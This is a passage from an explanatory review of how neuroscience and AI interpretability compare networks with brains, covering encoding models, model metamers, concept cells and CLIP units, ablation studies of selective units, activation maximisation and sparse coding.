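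A good prediction score shows that a weighted sum of a layer's activations contains information also present in the voxel's response. The score does not show which of the layer's thousands of features carry that information, according to *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026).

### Better recognition brought better fit, for a while

Daniel Yamins, Ha Hong and colleagues, in James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT, made encoding models central to vision research in 2014 with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed monkeys 5,760 pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds, recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, and measured how well a range of models predicted the responses. Models that recognised objects better also predicted the responses better, with a correlation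 of 0.87 in the main comparison. The best network explained 48.5% of the explainable variance, roughly twice as much as earlier models. Its top layer fitted the inferior temporal cortex best and a middle layer fitted V4 best, matching the order of the two regions in the brain's visual pathway.

Yamins and colleagues had trained that network only to recognise objects, and used the neural data only for the final regression. This suggested why the neurons respond as they do: recognising objects is hard, and any system that learns to do it well may have to develop similar intermediate stages.

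In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, Jonas Kubilius and colleagues, also in DiCarlo's group, turned the comparison into a public ranking called Brain-Score. It averaged a network's fit to V4, its fit to the inferior temporal cortex and its agreement with human errors. The leader, DenseNet-169, scored 0.549. CORnet-S came just behind at 0.544, even though its architecture was very different. It was much shallower and had feedback loops and four stages named after visual regions.

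The link between recognition accuracy and Brain-Score also weakened. Among networks that correctly classified at least 70% of the pictures in ImageNet (the standard test set), further gains in accuracy brought little or no gain in Brain-Score. In 2023, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported that the link had reversed, with the most accurate new networks becoming worse models of the inferior temporal cortex. Object recognition was evidently a useful training goal up to a point, after which engineers found ways to improve accuracy that the brain doesn't share.

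In 2024 Colin Conwell, Talia Konkle and colleagues compared 224 networks with human visual cortex. When other factors were held constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well, and so did networks with different training goals. The choice of training images mattered more. Encoding scores can therefore reflect differences in training images, but they barely reflect differences in training goals or wiring, and a mechanistic explanation would have to get the wiring right.

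In *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023), Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew, then tested whether the usual scores for comparing models with brains could identify that design from a set of candidates. The scores did not identify it reliably, and the results depended heavily on which images the researchers used.

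### Fit for the wrong reasons

Schrimpf and colleagues extended the approach to language in 2021, comparing 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading or listening. The best model, GPT-2 XL, reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling for fMRI responses to sentences, and models that predicted the next word more accurately tended to fit the recordings better. But the ceiling was a correlation of about 0.32, so a perfect score meant explaining about a tenth of the variance in the measurements. Networks with random weights also fit the recordings surprisingly well.

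Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same sentence data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). The sentences came from short passages, and the standard procedure assigned them to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences often ended up in different sets. Brain activity drifts slowly, which makes responses recorded close together alike whatever the words mean. Features that encoded only closeness in time predicted the responses better than GPT-2 XL did. When the team kept each passage within one set, sentence length and position accounted for the untrained network's success. Those two features, plus a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every context, accounted for most of the trained network's success.

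The text-only models that Toneva describes, which predicted auditory cortex activity through word length, are another case of this. Toneva adds that the group caught the error only because neuroscientists already understand auditory cortex fairly well. A similar confound could easily go unnoticed in regions that nobody understands, where an explanation would be most useful.

Larger language models may also fit brain activity better partly because they usually give the regression more activations to choose from. Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth found in 2023 that fit to fMRI rose steadily with model size, by about 15% between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in 2025 that size no longer reliably predicted fit once they controlled for the number of activations. They also found that, during training, fit tracked a model's grammatical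 ability more closely than its world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving.

### "Deep problems" and the replies

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues made the broadest case against inferring that a network works like the brain because it predicts brain activity. They mainly argue that a benchmark of natural photographs is a correlational study. Shape and texture nearly always go together in photographs, so a network that classifies by texture can predict neurons that respond to shape. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to vary one and hold the other fixed. Bowers and colleagues argue that when psychologists have run experiments of that kind, networks have reproduced almost none of the findings about human vision, such as that people group fragments into whole outlines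 and see an object as keeping its size as it moves away.

Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers later added that networks predicted activity in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex largely from the backgrounds of the pictures. This is a problem for a benchmark meant to measure object recognition.

The journal published the paper with more than two dozen commentaries. One, by Tal Golan, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. If a network sorts cats by their skin texture, that refutes only that network, and researchers can build another that uses shape. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues answered that any adequate theory of vision must take an actual image and produce a prediction, which most psychological theories cannot do. A theory of how people group dots may explain one experiment very well but predict nothing about a photograph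 of a street.

Both replies are good defences of building networks, but neither justifies inferring a shared mechanism from a high score. Controlled experiments can also serve as benchmarks for networks, and the results so far support Bowers's side. By Bowers's account, a 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* found that models trained on both pictures and text fail most of the psychological experiments in a collection called MindSet: Vision.

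Model metamers provide especially direct evidence. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks. They took a natural image $x$, started from noise, and adjusted the noise until it became an image $x'$ that produced almost the same activations in a chosen layer:

$\min_{x'} \lVert a(x') - a(x) \rVert^2$

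If an image $x'$ produces the same activations as $x$ at one layer of a network, every later layer also responds identically to both, so the network gives them the same label. Such an image is called a metamer of $x$. If the network discarded the same information as human vision, people would recognise $x'$ too. For metamers matched at late layers, they usually couldn't, and often saw only noise. The same happened with sounds. Networks also tended not to recognise each other's metamers, so much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Networks that scored well on the standard brain benchmarks did not have more recognisable metamers, so the benchmarks had not detected this difference from human perception.

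This is a fault in particular networks, and training them to resist deliberately misleading images makes their metamers more recognisable. In a related test, Golan, Kriegeskorte and colleagues synthesise "controversial stimuli", images on which two models disagree, and ask people which model is right. Two models may agree on nearly every ordinary photograph, but a computer can search a huge space of possible images for ones on which they differ. Kriegeskorte was still promoting the strategy in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

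### Do language models explain how the brain handles language?

The best evidence for encoding models comes from using them to choose new experiments. Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2024) fitted GPT-2 XL to the responses of the language network, a set of brain regions that respond much more to language than to other tasks. They then used the model to search a large collection of text for sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses, and scanned new people reading them. As predicted, the "drive" sentences raised the response by about 86% over ordinary sentences, and the "suppress" sentences lowered it by about 98%.

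Bowers considers this a weak test. The sentences that strongly drove brain activity were odd and hard to process, and those that suppressed it were easy, so many theories would have predicted the direction of the effect, and many people with no theory would have guessed it. This is a fair objection to treating the result as evidence for GPT-2's particular mechanism. The practical achievement still stands, because guessing from difficulty alone would not pick sentences with such large effects from a huge collection.

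Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, concluding that language models are plausible models of the brain's own computations and that refining symbolic theories will not explain how language arises from neurons. They argue that rule-based systems worked for narrow problems but could never handle how much meaning depends on context, while language models have mastered it. The models do so by encoding grammar, meaning and context together as one pattern across many units, much as populations of neurons appear to. Their strongest argument is that no symbolic theory has ever produced fluent language or predicted brain activity during an ordinary conversation.

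Elliot Murphy, a neuroscientist of language in Houston, defends the symbolic view that the mind combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, and that the resulting tree determines the meaning. "Old men and women" has two meanings because its words can be combined into two different trees. Murphy's ROSE model proposes how brain rhythms could do this, with fast activity combining the words and phrases and slower rhythms keeping track of the larger structure. On this view, a theory of language has to specify these operations, which a regression that predicts a voxel's activity does not do. Murphy and colleagues also reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 failed tests of basic sentence structure, but o3 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

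The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because a pattern of activity can encode a syntactic tree. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, note general agreement that language models represent parts of speech and grammatical relations, and that these representations affect what the models do. Researchers still disagree about whether the brain builds such structure with distinct operations, and a high encoding score is compatible with either answer.

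A more specific problem is which part of the network researchers examine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (2025), Joseph Denning, Idan Blank and colleagues tested whether models distinguish "the tiger chased the panther" from "the panther chased the tiger". People judge such sentences to be very different in meaning. In four fairly small models, how similar the activations were for two sentences depended on the sentences' grammatical form and hardly on who was chasing whom. Some of the attention operations did carry that information. Most encoding models use only the activations, so an encoding model could fit a brain region well while leaving out who did what to whom.

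Researchers have begun to replace the opaque activations with features that people can read. Chandan Singh, Richard Antonello and colleagues had an AI system answer plain questions about each moment of a story. Nastase, reviewing the study in *Open reviews* (2026), notes that 35 questions predicted fMRI activity about as well as a language model's much longer lists of numbers. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into separate features, and adds a measure of how unexpected each word is. It finds that the model's general features predict brain activity, rather than a few idiosyncratic ones, which is better support for a real correspondence than a prediction score alone. The results from the 35 questions weaken the case that the brain works like a language model, because the questions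 predict about as well with no language-model mechanism in the regression.

### Models trained on the brain itself

All these networks learned from pictures or text. A foundation model of the brain learns instead from neural recordings, usually a great many, and researchers then adapt it to new individuals or tasks.

The best-known example is a network that Eric Wang and colleagues in the MICrONS consortium described in *Nature* in April 2025. They trained it on recordings from about 135,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. The mice watched action movies while a microscope tracked calcium, which rises inside a neuron when it fires. The network predicts responses to kinds of stimuli it was never trained on. It also works for new mice if researchers keep the shared part of the network and fit only the connections to the new neurons. According to *Why neural foundation models work* in The Transmitter,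 those connections can indicate which visual area a neuron is in and can distinguish as many as 11 types of excitatory cell.

The consortium had also mapped the wiring of one of the mice with an electron microscope. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the model to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the scene it responds. They found that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect, even across layers and visual areas. The model gave them clean estimates of tuning that would have taken too many hours to measure in the animal. The predictive model helped establish this fact about circuits, but the explanation came from combining the model with the wiring map.

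Meta's TRIBE v2 does something similar with human fMRI. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that the model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of scans of 720 people, predicts responses to new videos, sounds and text, and is several times as accurate as linear encoding models. The first TRIBE fed the activations of existing text, audio and video networks into a transformer instead of the usual weighted sum. This flexibility improves prediction but makes the result harder to interpret, since the transformer may compute things that neither the original networks nor the brain compute. Both projects depended on years of work to standardise data across laboratories.

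Serre and Pavlick use Ptolemy's astronomy to show why accurate prediction may not be enough to explain the brain. Ptolemy predicted the planets' movements well with circles upon circles around a stationary Earth. In a modern parallel, researchers trained networks on simulated orbits that all followed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics problems, so they had not learned the laws, even though the laws were simple. Brains are far more complicated, and nobody knows the right explanation in advance. An essay in The Transmitter makes a similar point by contrasting predictive models with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which both predict the shape of a spike and explain it by the flow of sodium and potassium.

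Toneva proposes a middle course called brain-tuning, in which researchers continue training an existing language model on brain recordings of people listening to stories. The tuned models better predict brain activity for new people and new stories, and the improvement comes from more than word length. Toneva suggests then analyzing the models' internals to generate hypotheses about auditory cortex. Interpretability would then be a necessary second step, and the prediction score would serve only to select which model to study.

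### Brunton and Mineault, November 2026

Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink, among others, have released or begun building foundation models of brains this year. The teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Stanford plans to collect data for five years to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Bing Wen Brunton, of the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about AI and the brain, discussed the bet in a debate published by *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November.

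Brunton argues in the Society for Neuroscience's *Featured Panel Sessions* that brains evolved to control bodies, and that studying neural computation without a body limits what anyone can learn. The same command from motor cortex moves an arm differently depending on the arm's position, and the movement changes what the animal sees and feels next. A model that only maps stimuli to responses leaves out this loop, so it may predict brain activity very well without explaining what the activity is for.

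Mineault argues that foundation models are creating an ecosystem of shared data and tools in which prediction leads to mechanistic insight. A researcher can run a million simulated experiments overnight, choose the few that best separate two theories, and test those in animals. The mouse wiring result and the sentences that drove the language network are good precedents. Mineault's argument requires only that the model make explanations easier to find, even if the model isn't an explanation itself.

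On present evidence, Mineault is right that prediction can speed up the search for mechanisms, at least in sensory cortex, where experimenters control the input. Brunton's objection is stronger for movement and for behaviour an animal chooses. An enormous dataset might contain enough examples of every posture, goal and state of attention for a model to learn their effects, but more hours of fMRI would not provide them, because people in a scanner have to lie still.

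## What can be learned by studying one neuron at a time?

An encoding model predicts many neurons or voxels at once, but physiologists have traditionally recorded from one neuron at a time, showing the animal one thing after another and noting what makes the neuron fire. Hubel and Wiesel found the edge-sensitive neurons of V1 this way, and later physiologists found neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that respond to faces. If neurons at each stage respond to something more complex than those at the stage before, the last stage could contain a neuron that responds to a single person.

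The term "grandmother cell" has come to mean a neuron that responds to one specific, meaningful thing. The Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted such neurons in 1967, but their usual name comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the joke, a neurosurgeon erased the concept of "mother" from a brain by destroying the several thousand neurons that represented it, and then turned to the neurons for "grandmother".

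Most neuroscientists thought the idea was silly. They asked whether a person would stop recognizing their grandmother if her neuron died, and how a brain could have enough neurons for every view of every object. (The first objection doesn't apply to Lettvin's story, which has thousands of neurons per relative.) Charles Sherrington had argued in 1940 for a "million-fold democracy" of neurons, and the face neurons seemed to support this. Each one responds to many different faces, so only a group of them can indicate whose face it is.

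### One person in many pictures

Strong evidence for more specific neurons came from people with severe epilepsy. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight patients. Doctors had placed electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region important for memory, to find where the seizures began. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. For each picture that made a neuron fire, the researchers used a later session to show three to eight different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

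The electrodes picked up 993 separate signals, 343 from single neurons and the rest from small clusters of neurons. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to 2.8% of the pictures shown. Fifty-one of the 132 each responded to different pictures of one particular person, building, animal or object. One neuron fired about five spikes for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and almost none for the other 80 pictures in the session. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. It also fired for Berry dressed as Catwoman, but not for other images of Catwoman.

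Eight of the 132 units responded both to pictures of a person or object and to the written name. One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a cluster of neurons in that patient's hippocampus fired for pictures of both buildings and for the words "Sydney Opera". The cluster therefore responded to what the patient thought the picture showed.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless declined to call these neurons grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things, and the Aniston neuron responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The responses were also too easy to find for each person to have only one neuron. The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons, so if only one responded to Aniston, an experiment that recorded from 100 would have one chance in ten million of including it. A later estimate,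 based on how often such recordings succeed, is that up to a million neurons respond to each familiar concept, so each neuron probably responds to several.

Neuroscientists keep finding what they now usually call concept cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons or clusters that each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the written name of what it showed.

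### A Spider-Man unit

In January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, an image network trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in CLIP that responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to drawings of Spider-Man, and to pictures of the word "spider". A person-detecting unit in an older network, used for comparison, hardly responded to drawings of faces or to text.

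CLIP's units resemble the human neurons in quite some detail. Both respond to a person's photograph, drawing and written name, and both also respond to related things. CLIP's Donald Trump unit also responds, though more weakly, to Mike Pence, much as the Aniston neuron responded to Kudrow. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images by hand to see what this unit responded to at every level of activation, which is a better check than looking only at the images that activate it most. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

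CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it recognises, and represents them with combinations of units instead. OpenAI could not find a San Francisco unit either, although CLIP can often identify photographs taken there. Goh and colleagues could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 units from one late layer. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

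The human neurons and the CLIP units also seem to serve different functions. People who have lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures, so concept cells probably matter more for memory than for recognition. Concept cells can also form quickly. For example, one patient had a neuron that responded to Quian Quiroga and three colleagues, who had been running experiments with that patient. CLIP's units help label the image, and they stop changing when training ends. Because they also respond to text, written words can easily make CLIP mislabel an image. When the word "iPod" was written across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave a 95.5% probability that the picture showed an iPod.

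Goh and colleagues used neuroscience to describe what they had found, and Nick Cammarata, one of the team, first drew the connection. Their tools came from machine learning. The comparison is apt, but it has not so far led to a new method or a confirmed prediction in either field.

### Does it matter if a unit is selective?

A unit's response to Spider-Man doesn't prove that the network needs that unit to recognise him. Interpretability researchers first had to measure the selectivity of many units at once, and then remove the selective ones to see what changed.

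David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT did the first of these in 2017 with a method called Network Dissection. They collected pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit $k$ they marked the places in every picture where its activation was in the top 0.5% for that unit, a set of pixels $M_k$. They then compared these places with the pixels $L_c$ that people had labelled with concept $c$:

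$\text{IoU}(k, c) = \dfrac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$

This is the area the two sets share divided by the total area they cover. If it exceeded 0.04 for "lamp", say, the program labelled the unit a lamp detector. The threshold is low, so the label means only that the unit responds to lamps much more than expected by chance. Units in later layers matched concepts more often. When the researchers rotated a layer's axes, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, many of the detectors disappeared even though the layer still held the same information. Individual units therefore have some special status in these networks. A measure such as CKA cannot detect this status because rotation doesn't change it.

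Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter, using a measure adapted from neuroscience. If $\mu_{max}$ is a unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all the other classes, then

$\text{selectivity} = \dfrac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$

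A unit that averages 6 for aeroplanes and 2 for everything else scores $4/8 = 0.5$. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed on new pictures.

They did this in a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

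When Morcos and colleagues also removed growing numbers of units, networks that had memorised random labels got worse much faster than networks that had learned real categories. Among 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, those that held up better as units were removed also classified new pictures better, with a rank correlation of 0.914. Networks that classify new pictures well therefore seem to spread their information across many units. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the input that a unit responds to most, could be misleading.

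One reply was that average performance is the wrong thing to measure. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so removing a unit that is essential for recognising only one of them would lower overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Later in 2018, Zhou, Bau and colleagues measured the effect on individual classes. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity does little to predict its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it helps predict the effect on particular classes. In a later experiment, Bau's group removed the 20 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. The network then did barely better than chance at telling ski resorts from other scenes, but its accuracy across all scenes fell by less than one percentage point.

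That reply works less well for CIFAR-10, where losing one class of ten would be easy to notice. Redundancy is a better explanation there. If two units carry the same information, removing either one has no effect, but removing both may do a lot of damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, cites experiments in which removing many units together made selectivity look beneficial after all.

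Leavitt and Morcos also pointed out that ablation can only show whether a trained network uses its selective units. It cannot show whether the network had to develop them. They therefore changed the quantity that training minimises:

$L = L_{\text{classification}} - \alpha \cdot \text{average selectivity}$

Training reduces selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and increases it when $\alpha$ is positive. In one CIFAR-10 network, they cut selectivity by more than half without losing accuracy, and nearly to zero with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity made the networks less accurate. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their essay, concludes that class selectivity in single units may be a red herring.

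This may be true of finished networks but is wrong about training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class-selective units appear in the first few passes through the training images and then mostly fade. Ablating them during this early period did substantial damage, and preventing them from forming then made the final network worse. Suppressing them later had little effect.

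These results concern only selectivity for whole classes. A wheel detector responds to cars, lorries and bicycles, so it gets a low class-selectivity score even if it responds only to wheels. Morcos and colleagues said they had not tested features of this kind. A study by Ukita, also from 2018, tested one such feature, edge orientation, and found that removing units selective for it hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that a unit matters because it responds to one class, but they do not rule out useful detectors for simpler features. A later section discusses whether ablation can ever establish a mechanism.

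### Searching for the best image

A physiologist who shows a neuron only the pictures that come to mind may miss the one it would respond to most. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10000}$ versions, or about $10^{3010}$. With an artificial network, a program can search this space directly, by adjusting noise to excite a chosen unit, as Olah described. The technique is called activation maximisation, and Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in Montreal described it in 2009. Each step changes the image $x$ according to

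$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x)$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_x a(x)$ says, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes it, just as it computes the effect of each weight during training, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. If a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$ from two pixels, the gradient is $(2, -1)$, so each step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second half as much. For a simple unit like this, the best image at a given contrast is just a picture of its weights. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image does, so the search takes many steps.

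Neuroscientists soon used the method on their models. *Characterization of deep neural network features by decodability from human brain activity*, for example, adapted the code of Google's DeepDream program to find the preferred images of network units. Applying the method to real neurons was harder because it needs a gradient, and nobody can run backpropagation through a living brain to get one. Three groups published ways around this problem in 2019.

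*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used trial and error instead of the gradient. A network turned any list of 4,096 numbers into a picture with roughly the statistics of natural images. Each experiment began with 40 grey textures. A monkey saw each one for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from its inferior temporal cortex. The program kept the ten lists whose pictures had produced the strongest responses, made 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering them, and repeated the process for up to 250 generations.

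Ponce and colleagues first evolved images for artificial units, where they could check the answer, and these images usually produced a stronger response than any of 1.4 million photographs. They then ran 46 experiments in six monkeys. Over an experiment, the response to the evolved images rose by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey, while responses to a fixed set of reference pictures changed little. The best evolved image produced a significantly stronger response than the best reference picture in 24 experiments, and the reverse was true in one.

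At MIT, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo fitted an image network to recordings from monkey V4, then used this encoding model in place of the brain to compute images that should strongly activate particular V4 sites. They then showed the images to the monkeys. According to Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells*, 40 of the 59 sites responded more strongly to these images than to any picture of a real object, typically by 39%. For most of the neurons they tested, they could also raise one neuron's activity with little effect on its neighbours.

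In the same experiment, the model predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90% accuracy but responses to the synthetic images with only about 54% accuracy, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. A model can therefore be good enough to control a neuron and still mispredict many of its responses to images unlike the photographs the model was fitted to.

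The third group worked with mice. Walker and Sinz (2019), with colleagues in Andreas Tolias's laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, called their method an inception loop. On the first day they showed a mouse 5,000 natural images and recorded from more than 2,000 neurons in V1. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict the responses, and used gradient ascent to find the image that should most excite each of 150 neurons. Over the following days they located the same neurons under the microscope and showed the mouse those images. They also showed images that other methods had picked for the same neurons:

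| Synthesised image compared with | Neurons tested | Stronger response to synthesised image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 750 (five mice) | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best striped patch | 150 (one mouse) | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural image, cropped to match | 150 (one mouse) | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 150 (one mouse) | 102 | 62 | 11 |

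On average, only 1.6% of 5,000 natural images produced more than half the response that the synthesised image did. Walker and Sinz chose neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted well, so the method may work less well for other neurons.

### What the images changed

The mouse results contradicted the textbook description, dating from Hubel and Wiesel, of the best stimulus for a V1 neuron as an edge or a small patch of blurred stripes (a Gabor patch). Many of the synthesised images instead contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. The old description had lasted partly because physiologists tested neurons with edges and stripes, and partly because linear models can produce only a single filter. The finding may not hold for all mammals. Walker and Sinz suggest that complex features so early in the visual system may suit a small animal with little room for further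 processing. When Ponce and colleagues evolved images for a few sites in monkey V1, the images matched the orientations those sites were known to respond to.

Some of the images evolved for neurons in the inferior temporal cortex resembled parts of familiar things. Those evolved for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pink region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural pictures, that neuron responded most to the faces and torsos of monkeys. Images evolved for another recording site resembled a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown, which suggests that the monkey's experience had shaped the response. Other images fit no named category, so a physiologist choosing pictures by category would never have tried them.

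Ponce and colleagues also found that a neuron's invariance depends on the images used to test it. Neurons in this region are known for keeping their preferences when an object moves, grows or turns, but they did so less well for evolved images than for natural ones. A neuron may tolerate such changes to an image that excites it only moderately but not to one that is nearly ideal, so part of the known invariance may come from testing neurons with mediocre stimuli.

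The single image that most excites a neuron is still a poor summary of it. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes that most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to pictures with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Tests of mouse V1 with several different exciting images per neuron found many neurons that keep responding when the pattern shifts within one small area. The standard account of V1 does not explain this tolerance, and a single image per neuron would not have revealed it.

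### Do such images help people understand?

Researchers can misinterpret an image even when it strongly activates a neuron. Yong (2019) warned that Ponce's experiments could become "a glorified Rorschach test", in which researchers see what they expect to see. Ponce's team guarded against this by using an artificial network to find natural pictures similar to each evolved image. The neurons responded most to the similar pictures and least to the most dissimilar ones, so the evolved images carried information about the neurons' tuning regardless of how researchers interpreted them.

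In 2021, Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people can predict what activates an artificial unit. Participants saw either synthetic images made by activation maximisation or natural photographs that activated the unit strongly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with the synthetic images and 92% with the natural photographs, where guessing would give 50%. In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which activation maximisation produces arbitrary pictures unrelated to what the units do with normal input. Activation maximisation therefore helps people understand units, but a simple collection of photographs helps more and is harder to fake.

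Activation maximisation has been more useful in physiology, where researchers can test a synthetic image on the neuron itself. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* used evolved images to compare stages of the monkey's visual pathway, and found that these images resemble the parts of natural scenes that monkeys look at. Tolias was also a senior member of the team behind the 2025 foundation model of mouse visual cortex, which can replace the animal in many more searches of this kind. Activation maximisation is the clearest productive transfer among the ideas in this section, because it began in machine learning and physiologists used it to make predictions that experiments on living neurons confirmed.

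Researchers studying language models have largely stopped focusing on single units, because so many of them respond to unrelated things. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of its model Claude that kept steering conversations to the Golden Gate Bridge. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* compares this with the Jennifer Aniston neuron in its account of Cosyne. The comparison fits the concept, but Anthropic had found a pattern of activity across many units rather than a single one.

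## How did the theory of sparse and distributed codes shape the search for features in language models?

Neuroscientists say a network has a distributed code when it represents something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with a pattern across many units rather than with a single unit. They have argued for decades about how many neurons should help represent one thing. That argument led to a method for finding the hidden components of natural images, and interpretability researchers now use a closely related method to look for features in language models.

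### Local, distributed and sparse codes

Suppose neurons that are either on or off have to represent sixteen objects, which come in four shapes and four colours. A local code gives each object its own neuron, so it needs sixteen neurons. A code with four neurons for shape and four for colour needs eight, two of which are on at a time. A binary code needs only four, because four neurons have $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations of on and off.

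Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) borrow this example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in *Toy Models of Superposition* to show that "distributed" has two meanings. It can describe a code that represents independent properties separately, like the eight-neuron code, or one that represents more objects than it has neurons, like the binary code.

Dense codes such as the binary one use few neurons but fail when several things appear together. If one object switches on only the first neuron and another only the second, the two together look the same as a third object whose code has both neurons on. A sparse code is a compromise, with many neurons but only a few active at any moment. A hundred neurons can represent 100 things if one is active at a time, but there are 161,700 ways to have three active. Sparse codes may also save energy, since every spike uses some.

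### A code learned from photographs

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, used sparseness to explain why neurons in V1 respond to edges. They described each small patch of a photograph, $x$, as a sum of basic patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by an activity $a_i$, and looked for the patterns and activities that minimise

$E = \lVert x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$

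The first term is the reconstruction error, or how far the sum is from the real patch. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. If $S$ is the absolute value, for example, a single activity of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two activities of about 0.71, which have the same sum of squares, give a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours explaining a patch with a few strongly active patterns over many weakly active ones.

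The program alternates between two steps. In the first, called inference, it holds the patterns fixed and gradually adjusts their activities for each patch until $E$ stops falling. This makes the patterns compete. If one pattern already accounts for an edge, a similar pattern can't reduce the error further, so the penalty pushes its activity towards zero. In the second step, the program changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error.

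Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches of nature photographs. Most of the patterns became small sets of stripes, each with its own position, orientation and width, much like the stimuli that physiologists had found to excite V1 neurons, although the training objective didn't specify edges. Principal component analysis, which minimises reconstruction error alone, instead gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. The result offered an explanation for the neurons' tuning, which physiologists had only described, but it doesn't prove that V1 learns this way, since some other objectives produce similar patterns.

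### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of things, such as a particular picture during a particular task. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and colleagues argued that this mixed selectivity is useful because it lets a simple readout draw distinctions it otherwise couldn't.

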